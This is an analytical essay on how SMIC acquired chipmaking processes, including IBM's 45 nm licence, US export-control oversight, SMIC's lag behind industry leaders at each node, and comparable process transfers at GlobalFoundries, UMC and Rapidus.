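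GAO's 2008 report mentions the IBM contract only as an example of how companies in China gained technology from foreign partners, although GAO had interviewed both IBM and SMIC. A footnote to that sentence (number 21) adds only that SMIC was then producing at 65 nm and did not expect commercial production at 45 nm until 2009. The footnote does not mention an export licence. GAO's licence figures cover equipment and materials, so they would not have included an export licence for IBM's documents.

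The lack of a public record is weak evidence that no licence existed. The law kept individual applications confidential, and GAO had to take its examples from companies and public sources. SMIC announced some export licences in 2008, but neither it nor IBM announced one for the 45 nm process. Companies had no duty to announce their licences.

The rules also don't establish whether IBM needed an individual licence. Commerce told GAO that it had largely freed general-purpose processors from control in 2003, which suggests that much of the technology for making them was no longer sensitive. But the control list could be stricter on chip technology than on the chips. It is plausible that the government issued an individual licence, since IBM was sending a current-generation process to a Chinese company, but also that it found IBM needed none. In either case, the government had a chance to object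 to a deal that both companies had announced publicly, and SMIC received the process.

### Permission to start on 32 nm

SMIC (2008) announced on 27 October that it had US clearance for 32 nm work, six weeks before it reported its first working 45 nm wafers. Under US export licence rules, it could begin developing a 32 nm logic process in all of its own leading-edge fabs on 1 January 2009. For the Wuhan fab, which it managed for another company, it had also received individual licences to start research on 32 nm flash memory, which keeps data without power, from the same date. SMIC was considering making such memory for the American company Spansion in 2010.

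SMIC did not say which rule had allowed the logic work, but the permission may have come through the conditions on its tools. Both individual licences and the unpublished VEU letters could limit what a company made with American equipment, and a fixed starting date would make sense if officials had agreed to relax such a limit. If so, the government was deciding what SMIC could do with its machines, and SMIC would still have needed to find or develop a 32 nm process.

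The permission went well beyond either version of the generation rule. The most advanced American production in late 2008 was at 45 nm, so SMIC could begin developing the next node, 32 nm, before anyone in the United States was selling chips made on it. But the permission was for development, and SMIC did not say whether it could go on to volume production. This account comes from SMIC, and BIS has published no decision to compare it with.

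US export rules do not seem to have delayed SMIC's 45 nm production, since the company had clearance for 32 nm three years before it sold its first 45 nm wafers. A shortage of money, which left its Shanghai fab without enough tools, better explains the delay.

### The dispute over checks

Looser licensing depended on the US government being able to see what Chinese companies did with the equipment. Between fiscal years 2002 and 2007, Commerce approved 1,466 licences to export chip equipment and materials to China. Of these, 903 (62%) carried a condition requiring Commerce officials to check the goods after shipment. Commerce did not let GAO publish how many checks it made because it said the number would help violators. In 2002, GAO had found that US officials in China had made no checks on chip equipment in five years. A 2004 agreement with China allowed more checks, though GAO still described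 them as limited.

The VEU programme replaced these checks with visits to the approved companies. In October 2007 China's Ministry of Commerce barred companies from hosting foreign officials for export-control inspections without its permission. It also asked the US government to approve no more companies until the two governments had agreed on terms. When GAO's staff visited China in March 2008, the US Commerce Department's export control officer in Beijing knew of no procedures for the visits.

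GAO recommended that Commerce suspend the programme until the department had both an agreement with China and written procedures. GAO's report became public on the day SMIC announced its 32 nm permissions. GAO noted that the approved companies had long histories of using American exports responsibly, but it was concerned that Commerce could not confirm that this continued.

The Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, a research group that tracks arms proliferation, had called for a suspension in January. In *In China We Trust?* (2008), it argued that two of the first five companies should never have qualified. One was Hua Hong NEC, whose majority owner belonged to a state conglomerate that made military electronics and had a subsidiary under US sanctions. The other made aircraft parts and was partly owned by a Chinese maker of military aircraft. SMIC was not one of the two, but the risk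 the group described applied to any approved company. A company could import more than it needed and pass on the rest, and if officials found out, it might lose only its approved status.

Commerce rejected GAO's premise. It argued that the 2004 agreement already allowed inspections of VEU companies, that general procedures for checks existed, and that officials had to tailor each visit to the company. It also noted that only about 6% of chip equipment exports to China had gone through the programme in its first nine months. GAO replied that the 2004 agreement required paperwork from the Chinese government for each shipment, which defeated the purpose of the programme, and that the procedures for choosing whom to visit were still in draft.

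GAO was right that the arrangements were unfinished, and Commerce itself called the 2004 paperwork cumbersome. But as Commerce said, little equipment was involved at that point. By June 2008 only one of the three companies approved for chip equipment had received any under the programme. In January 2009 the two governments reached a classified agreement on visits. Commerce then began making them, and GAO recorded its recommendations as implemented.

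Neither side discussed how such checks would work for a process licence. An inspector can find an etching machine on the factory floor and compare it with the shipping record. A recipe is harder to track, because SMIC could keep its copy in Shanghai and still send another copy elsewhere.

SMIC remained a validated end-user until December 2016, when BIS removed it at the company's request, according to Visual Compliance's *Amendment to the Export Administration Regulations* (2016). Four years later BIS put SMIC on the Entity List.

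## SMIC's 65, 28 and 14 nm processes and the lag at each

Nobody knows how long SMIC would have taken to reach 45 nm without IBM's process, so the closest comparison is its record at other nodes. SMIC developed its 65 nm process itself, worked with IBM on 28 nm, and reached 14 nm with the help of a joint research company and engineers who had worked for competitors. If buying a complete process platform saves a lot of time, SMIC should have been less late at 45 nm than at those three nodes.

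SMIC's own labels are too loose for comparing when it reached the same stage on each process. It described 45/40 nm as being in early risk production at 0.3% of revenue, but 14 nm as being in mass production at 1% of wafer revenue. A safer milestone is first revenue, meaning the first quarter in which SMIC reported sales of wafers made on the process.

### When 65 nm production began

SMIC has given conflicting accounts of its 65 nm production in the third quarter of 2009. In September 2009, it told shareholders that it had just begun risk production on its low-power 65 nm process. Eighteen months later, SMIC (2011) dated mass production to that same quarter and said it had shipped more than 10,000 wafers since then.

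SMIC's sales figures show that it had its first 65 nm revenue in the third quarter of 2009 and reached volume production at the very end of that year or in 2010. SMIC (2010) put 65 nm at 0.0% of wafer revenue in the last quarter of 2008, 0.5% (about $1.5 million) in the third quarter of 2009 and 2.5% (about $7.8 million) in the fourth. The third-quarter figure looks like risk production and the fourth-quarter figure like the start of a ramp. The process then brought in about 5% of wafer revenue in 2010. The later account probably counts from the first wafers that customers paid for.

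Intel had been selling 65 nm processors since about the end of 2005, which puts SMIC about three and three-quarter years behind.

The lag was at least as long at larger volumes. In the last quarter of 2008, TSMC got 27% of its wafer revenue from 65 nm, while SMIC had no 65 nm revenue. SMIC's 65 nm share averaged 18.5% in 2011 and was close to a third of total revenue by the second quarter of 2012, so it must have passed TSMC's 2008 level in between, about three years later.

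### 28 nm: joint development with IBM

SMIC signed its 28 nm agreement with IBM in the first quarter of 2012, just after its first 45/40 nm sales. It had bought the 45 nm process nearly finished, but it was a development partner for 28 nm, so its engineers stood to learn more. SMIC expected the work to save time and narrow its gap with the industry's leaders.

SMIC did not publish the terms of the IBM agreement. The value of purchased technology and similar assets on its balance sheet rose from $179 million to $235 million in the first half of 2012, but SMIC did not say how much of the increase came from the agreement.

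SMIC received US clearance to start 32 nm research in January 2009 and spent part of its 2010 capital budget on it. The research doesn't seem to have led to a commercial process, since SMIC's later process lists go straight from 45/40 nm to 28 nm. Its engineers may have used some of the 32 nm work in developing 28 nm, which would make the IBM agreement look more productive than it was.

TSMC was selling 28 nm wafers before SMIC signed, and they made up 2% of its wafer revenue in the last quarter of 2011. SMIC (2015) reported its first 28 nm revenue, which it called small, for the third quarter of 2015. The lag was three and three-quarter years, or slightly more if TSMC had sales before the last quarter of 2011.

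A lack of tools is a weaker explanation for this delay than for the one at 45 nm. In late 2014, SMIC aimed to have enough equipment in Shanghai by the end of the year to make 6,000 wafers a month at 28 nm (SMIC 2014), over 40% of the Shanghai 300 mm fab's 2015 capacity. If SMIC met the target, it had the tools ready at least two quarters before it had any 28 nm chips to sell. It was also in much better financial health than in 2009, with its fabs full and its profits rising. The delay more likely came from the process itself or from customers' reluctance to use it.

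Sales of 28 nm wafers also grew slowly, reaching only 8.0% of SMIC's wafer revenue in 2017, two years after they began. In the quarter when SMIC booked its first 28 nm revenue, TSMC was already getting 27% of its wafer revenue from 28 nm and 21% from its newer 20 and 16 nm processes (TSMC, 2015).

SMIC's early 28 nm chips also used an older transistor design. The company began producing a 28 nm version with high-k metal gates only in 2017, according to its social responsibility report for that year. Intel had introduced those gates at 45 nm ten years earlier. Measured by transistor design rather than node name, SMIC was much further behind than the first revenue figure suggests.

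### 14 nm: joint research and a new chief executive

At 14 nm SMIC had to switch from flat transistors to FinFETs, in which the silicon that carries current stands up as a thin fin and the gate wraps around three sides of it. This gives the gate more control than one lying flat on top, so less current leaks when the transistor is off. SMIC had no earlier FinFET process to build on, and its IBM licence for 45 nm covered only flat transistors.

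In 2015 SMIC set up a research company with the Chinese electronics maker Huawei, the American chip designer Qualcomm, and imec, a Belgian institute that develops chipmaking techniques with manufacturers and toolmakers. The company's first project was a 14 nm process. Huawei and Qualcomm designed chips but did not manufacture them, so they were probably more useful as investors and future customers, who could tell SMIC what their designs needed. Imec was the more likely source of manufacturing know-how.

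SMIC paid for most of the development through its own research budget. It spent $237 million on research and development in 2015 and $427 million in 2017. In 2019 it spent about $690 million, or 22.1% of revenue, according to SMIC's *Annual Report 2020*. Spending from 2015 to 2019 totalled about $2.3 billion. Some of that went to 28 nm and other products, but the total is about eleven times what SMIC spent on all bought technology between 2007 and 2009.

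SMIC also appointed Liang Mong Song, a former senior research director at TSMC, as co-chief executive in October 2017. He came from Samsung, where he had led the move to 14 nm. SMIC's 14 nm process was already in development when he arrived. SMIC (2020) reported that the process entered mass production in the last quarter of 2019 and contributed 1% of wafer revenue. At SMIC's average sales for that year, 1% of a quarter's revenue is a little under $8 million.

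Intel sold the first 14 nm processors in late 2014, so SMIC was about five years behind. Among foundries, Samsung started about half a year before TSMC, which was shipping chips made on its competing 16 nm process by the third quarter of 2015.

### The lag at each node

The table dates every process by its first revenue. The leader is the first company to sell chips at that node, except at 28 nm, where it is TSMC because Intel had no process of that name.

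| Node | Main source of SMIC's process | Leader's first revenue | SMIC's first revenue | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 nm | Developed in-house | Intel, about the end of 2005 | Third quarter of 2009 | About 3¾ years |
| 45/40 nm | Process licence from IBM, extended by SMIC to 40 nm | Intel, November 2007 | Fourth quarter of 2011 | About 4 years |
| 28 nm | Development in cooperation with IBM | TSMC, fourth quarter of 2011 at the latest | Third quarter of 2015 | At least 3¾ years |
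| 14 nm | In-house work, joint research and recruitment | Intel, late 2014 | Fourth quarter of 2019 | About 5 years |

SMIC's lag at 45/40 nm, where it licensed IBM's process, was about the same as at 28 nm and at 65 nm, which it had developed without a process licence. Only the lag at 14 nm stands out, and 14 nm was the hardest of the four processes.

The result changes if TSMC is treated as the leader at every node. TSMC reported 0% of wafer revenue from 40/45 nm in the last quarter of 2008 and 4% in the third quarter of 2009. Its first significant sales therefore came in the first nine months of 2009, between two and three years before SMIC's. SMIC trailed TSMC by at least three and three-quarter years at 28 nm and by more than four years at 14 nm. Of these three nodes, SMIC's lag was shortest at 45 nm, the licensed one, by a year or more.

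But that advantage disappeared once SMIC had to produce in quantity. SMIC began volume shipments at 45/40 nm only in the last quarter of 2012, a year after its first revenue from the process and five years after it signed with IBM. TSMC had announced volume production in November 2008, four years earlier. TSMC's 40/45 nm processes went from nothing to 9% of its wafer revenue within a year. SMIC's stood at 10.4% in the third quarter of 2014, almost three years after the first sales.

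Node names make all of these figures somewhat imprecise. SMIC reports revenue by generation, so its "45 nm" category includes its own 40 nm version and 38 nm products.

SMIC's first sales at each node came four years after the 45 nm licence, three and a half years after the 28 nm agreement and more than four years after the founding of the 14 nm research company. These intervals only approximate development time, since SMIC had started on smaller nodes before it signed with IBM in 2012. Still, licensing a finished process did not get SMIC to market noticeably faster than joint development did.

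### Why four nodes cannot isolate the effect of a licence

Four nodes, only one of them with a bought platform, are too few to measure the licence's effect. The lags at 65, 28 and 14 nm average 4.2 years, with a standard deviation of 0.7, and the 4.0-year lag at 45/40 nm is 0.2 years shorter than that average. If the other three lags are treated as random draws from those SMIC would have had without a complete process licence, a standard 95% interval for the difference runs from nearly four years shorter to more than three years longer. These figures are consistent with the licence saving SMIC two years or no time at all.

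SMIC also developed each node under different conditions, and some of the differences alone would have changed the lag. The global slump and the shortage of money hit 65 nm and 45 nm but not 28 nm. The step to FinFETs made 14 nm harder than any earlier node. The leaders' pace varied too, and the lag grows when the leader speeds up and shrinks when the leader slows down, whatever SMIC does.

The lag also depended on customers. In mid-2011, SMIC (2011) blamed a fall in revenue partly on customers who had skipped 65 nm to work on 45 nm. Another customer had given up its cheaper phone chips. A foundry cannot book revenue from a process until someone has designed a chip for it, so the first large order can come a year or more after the process is finished. SMIC expected meaningful revenue from 45/40 nm in 2012, but volume shipments began only in the last quarter of that year.

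SMIC also chose which process to buy. It went to IBM when its research budget was small and its 65 nm process was late, and without the licence it might have fallen further behind at 45 nm than at the other nodes. A four-year lag could therefore be a good result. The same problem arises with any voluntary purchase, since the companies that most need a process are the most likely to buy it.

Finally, some of what SMIC's engineers learned from IBM's 45 nm process, such as how to grow silicon-germanium beside a transistor, would have been useful at 28 nm. If the licence shortened the lag at 28 nm too, comparing the lags at 45 and 28 nm understates its value. Comparing 45 nm with 65 nm also understates it if some of the know-how behind 65 nm came from outside the company, as TSMC argued in court was true of much of SMIC's know-how.

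### TSMC's trade secrets

TSMC sued SMIC several times between December 2003 and August 2004, accusing it of infringing patents and taking trade secrets about how to run a fab and manufacture chips. A process licence transfers the same kind of unpublished knowledge under contract. The companies settled in January 2005. SMIC admitted no liability, agreed to pay $175 million over six years, and exchanged patent licences with TSMC.

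In August 2006 TSMC sued SMIC again in California, this time for breaching their settlement as well as misusing trade secrets. SMIC responded with its own claims, including a suit in Beijing for unfair competition and defamation. In early November 2009 the California jury found against SMIC on the trade secrets. SMIC suspended trading in its shares on 4 November and settled on 9 November, before the court had decided all of SMIC's claims and defences. SMIC's founder, Richard Chang, stepped down as chief executive within days.

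Under the second settlement, SMIC agreed to:

- pay TSMC $200 million over four years, in place of about $40 million still due from 2005;
- give TSMC about 8% of its shares, with a warrant that could raise the stake to about 10%;
- give up the exchange of patent licences from 2005.

The two companies also agreed not to sue each other over trade secrets again, although either could still sue over patents.

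Across the two settlements, SMIC agreed to pay about $335 million in cash, excluding the $40 million that the second one cancelled, plus the shares and warrant. The cash alone was considerably more than IBM's fee, which was probably below $212 million. The settlements also covered patents and the costs of a long dispute, so they are not a price for just the know-how. But if TSMC's methods did shorten SMIC's early development, SMIC paid more for them than for a licensed process.

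If SMIC broke the second settlement with TSMC, it would owe $44 million plus 5% of its foundry revenue from processes at 90 nm and larger for 20 years. On 2009 sales, the royalty would have been about $50 million a year. The royalty excludes processes at 65 nm and smaller, which suggests that TSMC's claims were mostly about older generations.

This makes 65 nm a doubtful example of what SMIC could do alone. A company builds each process on the one before, reusing many of the steps and much of the experience. If SMIC's 130 nm or 90 nm process drew on TSMC's methods, its 65 nm process probably did too, indirectly. Without those methods, SMIC might have reached 65 nm later, and the 45 nm licence would look more useful by comparison. The public filings don't show how much of TSMC's know-how SMIC used or how much time it saved.

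In its annual report for 2009, SMIC told investors that it depended on technology partners to advance its processes and expected to keep needing licences to make some advanced wafers. If it could not get the licences, it might have to develop the technology internally, which would cost more and delay its products.

### Recruiting engineers as a route for know-how

An engineer who has already brought up a process has know-how that no contract has to list, including what not to try. When TSMC sued Liang over his work for Samsung, it argued that he could save Samsung time and money by advising it on which direction to take, even if he never disclosed a secret.

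Liang had left TSMC in February 2009. He taught at a South Korean university with ties to Samsung before officially joining Samsung in July 2011. More than 20 other former TSMC employees also went there. Samsung was then struggling to move from 28 to 20 nm. Liang urged it to skip 20 nm and go straight to 14 nm, and Samsung reached mass production before TSMC.

The Samsung case is relevant to process licensing because Samsung had licensed technology from IBM. Experts compared four generations of chips from Samsung, IBM and TSMC under electron microscopes and found that Samsung's chips at first resembled IBM's and differed clearly from TSMC's, but became very similar to TSMC's in the years after 2009. If that is right, Samsung moved from a design it had licensed to one much closer to its main competitor's. However, TSMC commissioned the study to support its case, and companies solving the same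 problem with the same tools can arrive at similar designs independently.

A Taiwanese court first ruled for Liang, because his agreement not to work for a competitor had expired and he had a right to work. The appeal court sided with TSMC, citing the university's links to Samsung, and the Supreme Court barred him from working for Samsung until the end of 2015. That restriction had ended by the time SMIC hired him in 2017.

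His contribution to SMIC's 14 nm process is harder to judge. SMIC had the process in mass production two years after he arrived, which is consistent with a large contribution, but it had already been working on the process for at least two years, with a fast-growing research budget. Some improvements around that time also came before him. SMIC (2017) reported a 38.9% rise in 28 nm revenue for the third quarter of 2017 in a release that named him as co-chief executive, but he joined only after that quarter ended.

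Chiang Shang-yi, who had been Liang's boss at TSMC, was an independent non-executive director of SMIC from December 2016 until mid-2019, while the company was developing its 14 nm process. Non-executive directors do not run development, so it is unclear how much he contributed to the process. He returned as deputy chairman in late 2020, and Liang complained that nobody had consulted him about the appointment.

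Export controls can restrict a process licence more easily than the hiring of an engineer. IBM's agreements with SMIC were contracts between companies, which a government could review before any documents moved. A US rule on process licences would not have stopped Liang, who is Taiwanese and went to SMIC after working in Taiwan and South Korea. The court order that had kept him from Samsung protected TSMC's business for a limited time. If SMIC had lost access to IBM's process in 2007, it could still have tried to hire people who had developed such a process.

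## Bought processes at GlobalFoundries, UMC and Rapidus

SMIC bought only one complete process platform, so its history can't show how long such a transfer normally takes. Three other foundries have since built on another company's technology, none of them in a country that the US was trying to hold back with chip controls. GlobalFoundries licensed Samsung's 14 nm process in 2014 and began production about a year later. Taiwan's United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC) licensed FinFET technology from IBM in 2012 and took almost five years to begin production. Japan's Rapidus has worked with IBM on a 2 nm process since 2022 and plans to start production around 2027.

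### Samsung's 14 nm process at GlobalFoundries

GlobalFoundries started in 2009, when the American chip designer AMD spun off its factories into a venture with an Abu Dhabi state investor. A year later it took over Chartered, the Singapore foundry that had been one of IBM's partners at 45 nm. According to Smith (2015), in *GlobalFoundries and AMD Announce First 14nm FinFET Sample Production Success*, GlobalFoundries was repeatedly late with new processes and gave up on its own 14 nm FinFET process before turning to Samsung. TSMC had the 28 nm market largely to itself for a couple of years, according to McLellan (2014), in *GlobalFoundries Gets a 14nm Process*.

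GlobalFoundries and Samsung announced the licence on 17 April 2014. GlobalFoundries (2014) describes it as a multi-year exclusive licence to a process that Samsung had developed. Samsung would run the process at its fabs in South Korea and Texas, and GlobalFoundries at Fab 8 in New York State. Customers could get the design kit immediately.

Samsung and GlobalFoundries aimed to make identical chips, which is unusual for a process licence. A customer could have either company make the same design. According to McLellan, large customers wanted a second supplier because Samsung, which also sells phones, competed with some of them. Samsung therefore had a reason to make sure its licensee succeeded.

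GlobalFoundries called the method "copy-smart". According to its web page, which the forum thread *Samsung and GLOBALFOUNDRIES announce 14nm collaboration* reproduces, the companies would coordinate materials, process recipes and tools, and regularly run the same test chips in each fab to check that the results matched. If a GlobalFoundries wafer came out worse than a Samsung one, engineers could compare the two and look for the step where they diverged. The April announcement doesn't mention an exchange of engineers, but the companies probably couldn't have kept their fabs matched without people from both sides sharing data.

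Samsung had qualified the process in its own fab in February 2014, two months before the announcement. GlobalFoundries qualified the first version at Fab 8 in January 2015, nine months after the announcement (GlobalFoundries, 2015), so it must have had working wafers before then. The interval from contract to working wafers may be somewhat longer than these dates imply, since the companies could have started the transfer before announcing it. GlobalFoundries showed a 14 nm wafer at its April briefing, but McLellan did not ask whether Fab 8 had made it.

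Production began soon after qualification. By early April 2015, the company's Abu Dhabi owner had reported that Fab 8 was starting to increase its 14 nm output (De Maesschalck, 2015, *Globalfoundries ramps up 14nm production*). A spokesperson put the yield on the lead product "in double digits" (PC Perspective, 2015, *GlobalFoundries achieves 14nm FinFET coming to new AMD products*). That could mean anything from 10% upwards, and a company with a high yield would probably have been more specific.

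Jones (2015) reports in *GlobalFoundries 14nm Process Update* that a faster second version passed qualification in September and that GlobalFoundries was shipping 14 nm parts by late October. In November AMD was still checking samples of its first products on the process, and GlobalFoundries expected full-scale production in 2016. A later GlobalFoundries timeline dates $1 billion of 14 nm revenue to 2017. After signing the contract, the company therefore took about a year to start production, at most 18 months to ship to customers, and about two years to reach full scale.

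GlobalFoundries' lag behind Samsung almost disappeared. Samsung announced mass production of its own 14 nm phone processors in February 2015 (Shen, 2015, *Samsung announces mass production of 14nm FinFET mobile chips*), only weeks before GlobalFoundries' output began to grow. TSMC was shipping chips from its competing 16 nm process by the third quarter of that year. GlobalFoundries had been a couple of years behind TSMC at 28 nm but was at most a few months behind at 14 nm.

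This is better evidence than anything in SMIC's record that a process licence can save time, because the same company, with the same wealthy owner, was late with its own process and then nearly on time with a bought one. But the 28 nm lag is an industry blogger's rough estimate, and GlobalFoundries also had FinFET experience from the process it cancelled, which must have made Samsung's process easier to adopt. SMIC had no such experience, and it brought out its 14 nm process about five years after Intel's.

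The 2014 announcement does not give a fee. The licence spared GlobalFoundries the cost of finishing its own process, but the company still had to pay for a fab. SemiWiki's *Fabless companies and the need for foundries* puts Fab 8's capacity at 60,000 wafers a month, including its 28 nm work. McLellan described Abu Dhabi's funding as almost unlimited and added that money alone doesn't produce a competitive process on time.

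### IBM's FinFET technology at UMC

UMC was an established foundry with its own research site when it signed an agreement with IBM on 29 June 2012. IBM licensed its 20 nm design kit and FinFET technology to UMC, and UMC (2012) expected this to speed up its own development.

UMC's licence was narrower than SMIC's or GlobalFoundries'. IBM was supplying targets and a new kind of transistor, and UMC had to work out much of the process itself. UMC had already developed a 20 nm process with flat transistors and meant to keep it, according to Silicon Semiconductor. It would adjust that process to match IBM's design rules and performance targets, then offer FinFETs as a low-power option. UMC's engineers would do the work in Tainan, Taiwan. UMC also stayed out of the Common Platform, IBM's alliance with Samsung and GlobalFoundries.

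A year later the companies extended their cooperation to 10 nm. UMC's *Companies to collaborate on advanced technology* (2013) describes the 2012 agreements as covering 14 nm FinFETs, which the original announcement had called 20 nm. The change is smaller than it sounds, because foundries' first FinFET processes generally put the new transistors under 20 nm-generation wiring, as Samsung's did, and companies named the result differently. UMC still described its 14 nm process as internally developed, with support and know-how from IBM.

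In June 2013 UMC and the design software company Synopsys announced that they had finished the design of UMC's first 14 nm test chip. UMC still had to make the chip, so working wafers came more than a year after the 2012 licence. UMC announced volume production of 14 nm chips for customers in February 2017, four years and eight months after the licence and about two years after GlobalFoundries started.

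UMC's fee for the IBM licence doesn't seem to have been a burden. A company spokesman declined to give eeNews Europe the figure but called the terms "reasonable and insignificant" for UMC's finances (*UMC licenses IBM technology for 20-nm FinFETs*).

IBM became less helpful as the project went on. By April 2014 the trade press was reporting that IBM wanted to sell at least part of its chip business, and GlobalFoundries bought the business in 2015. UMC's licensor stopped manufacturing chips commercially about two years before UMC reached volume production. It is unclear how much this slowed UMC, which was developing the process itself and might have needed the same time anyway. UMC never brought a 10 nm process to market.

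Export controls can't explain UMC's delay, because UMC could buy the tools it needed. UMC took longer to reach volume production than SMIC took to make its first 45/40 nm sales, but a fairer comparison is with SMIC's volume shipments, which began five years after its contract.

### IBM's 2 nm technology at Rapidus

Eight Japanese companies, including Toyota, Sony and NTT, founded Rapidus in 2022 to bring advanced chipmaking back to Japan. It had no fab and no earlier process of its own. On 13 December 2022 it agreed with IBM to develop IBM's 2 nm technology further and use it to manufacture chips in Japan (IBM (2022)).

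A 2 nm process of this kind uses gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate surrounds thin sheets of silicon on every side, giving better control of the current than a FinFET's gate. US export rules have covered technology for these transistors since 2024, but they have not stopped IBM's work with Rapidus. The fab also needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints finer patterns with light of a much shorter wavelength. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines.

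IBM had made its first 2 nm chip at its research laboratory in Albany, New York, but no longer had commercial fabs. According to IBM Research's *Leading the future of semiconductors in Japan*, scientists and engineers from Rapidus would join IBM's researchers in Albany to turn the design into chips ready for production. Rapidus was therefore a development partner, as SMIC was at 28 nm. In June 2024 IBM and Rapidus extended the partnership to packaging, which joins several chips into one product (IBM (2024)).

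The companies did not disclose the financial terms. According to an analysis on Design & Reuse, the deal would probably have two parts, an exchange of licences and a joint development agreement, and would extend beyond 2 nm.

Rapidus started a pilot line at its new fab in Hokkaido in April 2025 and processed its first wafers with 2 nm transistors in July, 31 months after the agreement. It spent almost all of that time building the fab, installing the tools and training engineers, and had working transistors about three months after the line started.

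Those wafers are not equivalent to SMIC's first yield lot. SMIC had at least described its yields as strong. Rapidus's president, Atsuyoshi Koike, did not disclose how many working chips the Rapidus wafers contained, according to Bloomberg's *Japan Inches Toward AI Goals With Rapidus' First Chip Prototype* (2025).

In November 2026, Shilov (2026) wrote that Rapidus was reportedly struggling with the next step, making working SRAM (static random-access memory) on its 2 nm process. SRAM, the fast memory inside a processor, is a standard early test because each cell normally uses six transistors that have to be closely matched, and a chip holds a great many cells. A 32-megabyte memory has about 268 million. If one cell in a million fails, the chip has about 270 bad ones, more than designers can easily work around with spare cells. A fab can therefore make good individual transistors and still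 be a long way from a working processor.

Rapidus had missed a summer target for working SRAM and its yields were improving slowly, according to *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028* (Faisal, 2026). If the reports are right, it had not reached the equivalent of SMIC's yield lot almost four years after signing with IBM.

Rapidus had planned to start mass production of all its 2 nm chips between October 2027 and March 2028. In December 2026 it kept that schedule only for standard chips, for uses such as cars and robots. Higher-performance chips for AI data centres will follow in the financial year starting in April 2028, or later. Faisal, who draws on the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, expects only limited volumes before then, because the large orders will probably be for the AI chips.

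The company blamed the change on customers, whose demands for AI chips had kept growing. That is at most part of the explanation. 环球网's *研发卡壳，日本“芯片国家队”推迟出货* (2026), also relaying Nikkei, reports that Rapidus had difficulty with the production techniques it needs for stable output. Rapidus now expects to release the design kit for standard chips in early 2027 and the high-performance kit around 2028, instead of both by March 2027, as it had planned. Standard chips need SRAM too, so the 2027 date also depends on Rapidus solving its memory problem.

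Rapidus was in talks with more than 60 companies, according to TrendForce's *Rapidus Reportedly Launches Back-End Prototype Line* (2026), but James (2026) notes in *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* that it still had no firm customer for volume production in July 2026. Chip designers have little reason to commit before they have a finished kit, and Rapidus is still changing the high-performance kit to suit their requests.

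Rapidus has far more money than SMIC had. By June 2026 the Japanese government had provided ¥2.6 trillion, or about $16.5 billion (TechNews, *Rapidus 拚量產晶片，日本政府加碼投資*, 2026). A funding round completed earlier that year raised ¥167.6 billion from private companies and included ¥100 billion of the public money (Semicon Leaders Asia, *Rapidus Secures ¥267.6 Billion to Advance 2nm Semiconductor Production*, 2026). The public support alone is more than 75 times the $212 million that SMIC spent on all bought technology between 2007 and 2009. That support pays for the fab, the tools and the development work, and the amount that goes to IBM is not known.

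Rapidus's planned output is modest for that sum. According to DIGITIMES, the company intends to start at 6,000 wafers a month and reach about 25,000 a month one year later, and it has to bring more than 200 tools into use at once. At full output it would make well under half as many wafers as Fab 8.

### Contract to working wafers, and contract to volume production

The table measures every interval from the date of the agreement or, for GlobalFoundries, its announcement.

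| Transfer | Agreement | Time to first working wafers | Time to first customer production | Time to volume production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM 45 nm to SMIC | December 2007 | About 1 year | About 4 years | About 5 years |
| Samsung 14 nm to GlobalFoundries | April 2014 | Under 9 months | 1 to 1½ years | About 2 years |
| IBM FinFET technology to UMC | June 2012 | More than 1 year | Under 4 years 8 months | 4 years 8 months |
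| IBM 2 nm to Rapidus | December 2022 | 2 years 7 months (transistors only) | 4 years 10 months to 5 years 3 months (planned) | More than 5 years (planned) |

The milestones don't match exactly. UMC's 2017 announcement may describe an early stage of volume production that SMIC would have called something else, and Rapidus's figures are targets that it has just loosened. But these differences amount to months, while GlobalFoundries finished about three years ahead of all the others.

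The time to first working wafers is a poor guide to the time to production. SMIC had working wafers almost as quickly as GlobalFoundries did, but then took at least three times as long to reach customers. Rapidus made working transistors within months of switching on its line, but a year later it was struggling with memory cells. A recipe seems to help most with getting the process to work at all. Raising the yield takes hundreds of small corrections to the buyer's own machines, which the documents can't contain.

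Samsung could help with the corrections because it was making them itself. It had already qualified the 14 nm process when GlobalFoundries signed, and it began mass production while GlobalFoundries was still getting started. Problems that appeared in one fab would often have appeared in the other. IBM could give SMIC and Rapidus less help of this kind. Its 45 nm process was close to production when SMIC bought it, but SMIC was not matching its fab to anyone else's. At 2 nm, IBM had a laboratory but no production line, so Rapidus is the first company to learn how to use the process in mass production.

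Identical tools probably mattered nearly as much. A buyer whose tools differ from the seller's has to find new settings and then check their effect on later steps. Samsung and GlobalFoundries avoided much of this work by matching their tools. Rapidus has chosen to process wafers one at a time, which suits small orders and quick delivery. If IBM developed some steps on machines that handle wafers in batches, fewer of its settings will carry over to Rapidus.

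Experience at the previous node helps a buyer, but UMC had plenty and was still slow. GlobalFoundries had made 28 nm chips and worked on FinFETs, while SMIC was still struggling with 65 nm when IBM's documents arrived. Rapidus has no experience at an earlier node, and it has hired and trained its staff while building its fab. Its difficulty with SRAM could come from its own inexperience as easily as from IBM's lack of production experience, and one case isn't enough to tell which.

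A company needs money for tools to bring a bought process into production, but having the money doesn't make the transfer quick. A lack of money held SMIC back. Rapidus has had generous funding, yet it is on course to be at least as slow, and GlobalFoundries was late at 28 nm while its owner was spending freely.

Customers played a larger part in GlobalFoundries' success. Large chip designers wanted a second source for Samsung's process, and AMD publicly backed the deal the day it was announced. Because the two companies shared a design kit, anyone designing for Samsung was also designing for GlobalFoundries. SMIC had lead customers in 2008 but no shared kit, and its design library was unfinished.

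GlobalFoundries had all of these advantages at once, so it is impossible to say how much each contributed. UMC had experience and Rapidus has money, but neither was enough to make the transfer fast. Only GlobalFoundries had a seller that was already bringing the same process into production on matching tools and wanted the buyer's chips to be interchangeable with its own.

By that standard, SMIC's four years were ordinary for a buyer of IBM technology, and they don't show that a process licence is a weak way to transfer technology. A Chinese foundry with a deal like GlobalFoundries' might have reached customers two or three years sooner than SMIC did, provided it could buy the same tools as the seller.

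## AMD's packaging and processor licences in China

A government can block a process licence only until the seller hands over the know-how. In 2016 AMD completed two deals with Chinese companies. It sold Tongfu Microelectronics an 85% stake in its two packaging plants, along with a permanent right to use the plants' methods. It also licensed a processor design to the joint ventures behind Hygon, a new Chinese chip company. The US government did not put the Hygon ventures on the Entity List until 2019, and it did not restrict who could package advanced chips until 2025.

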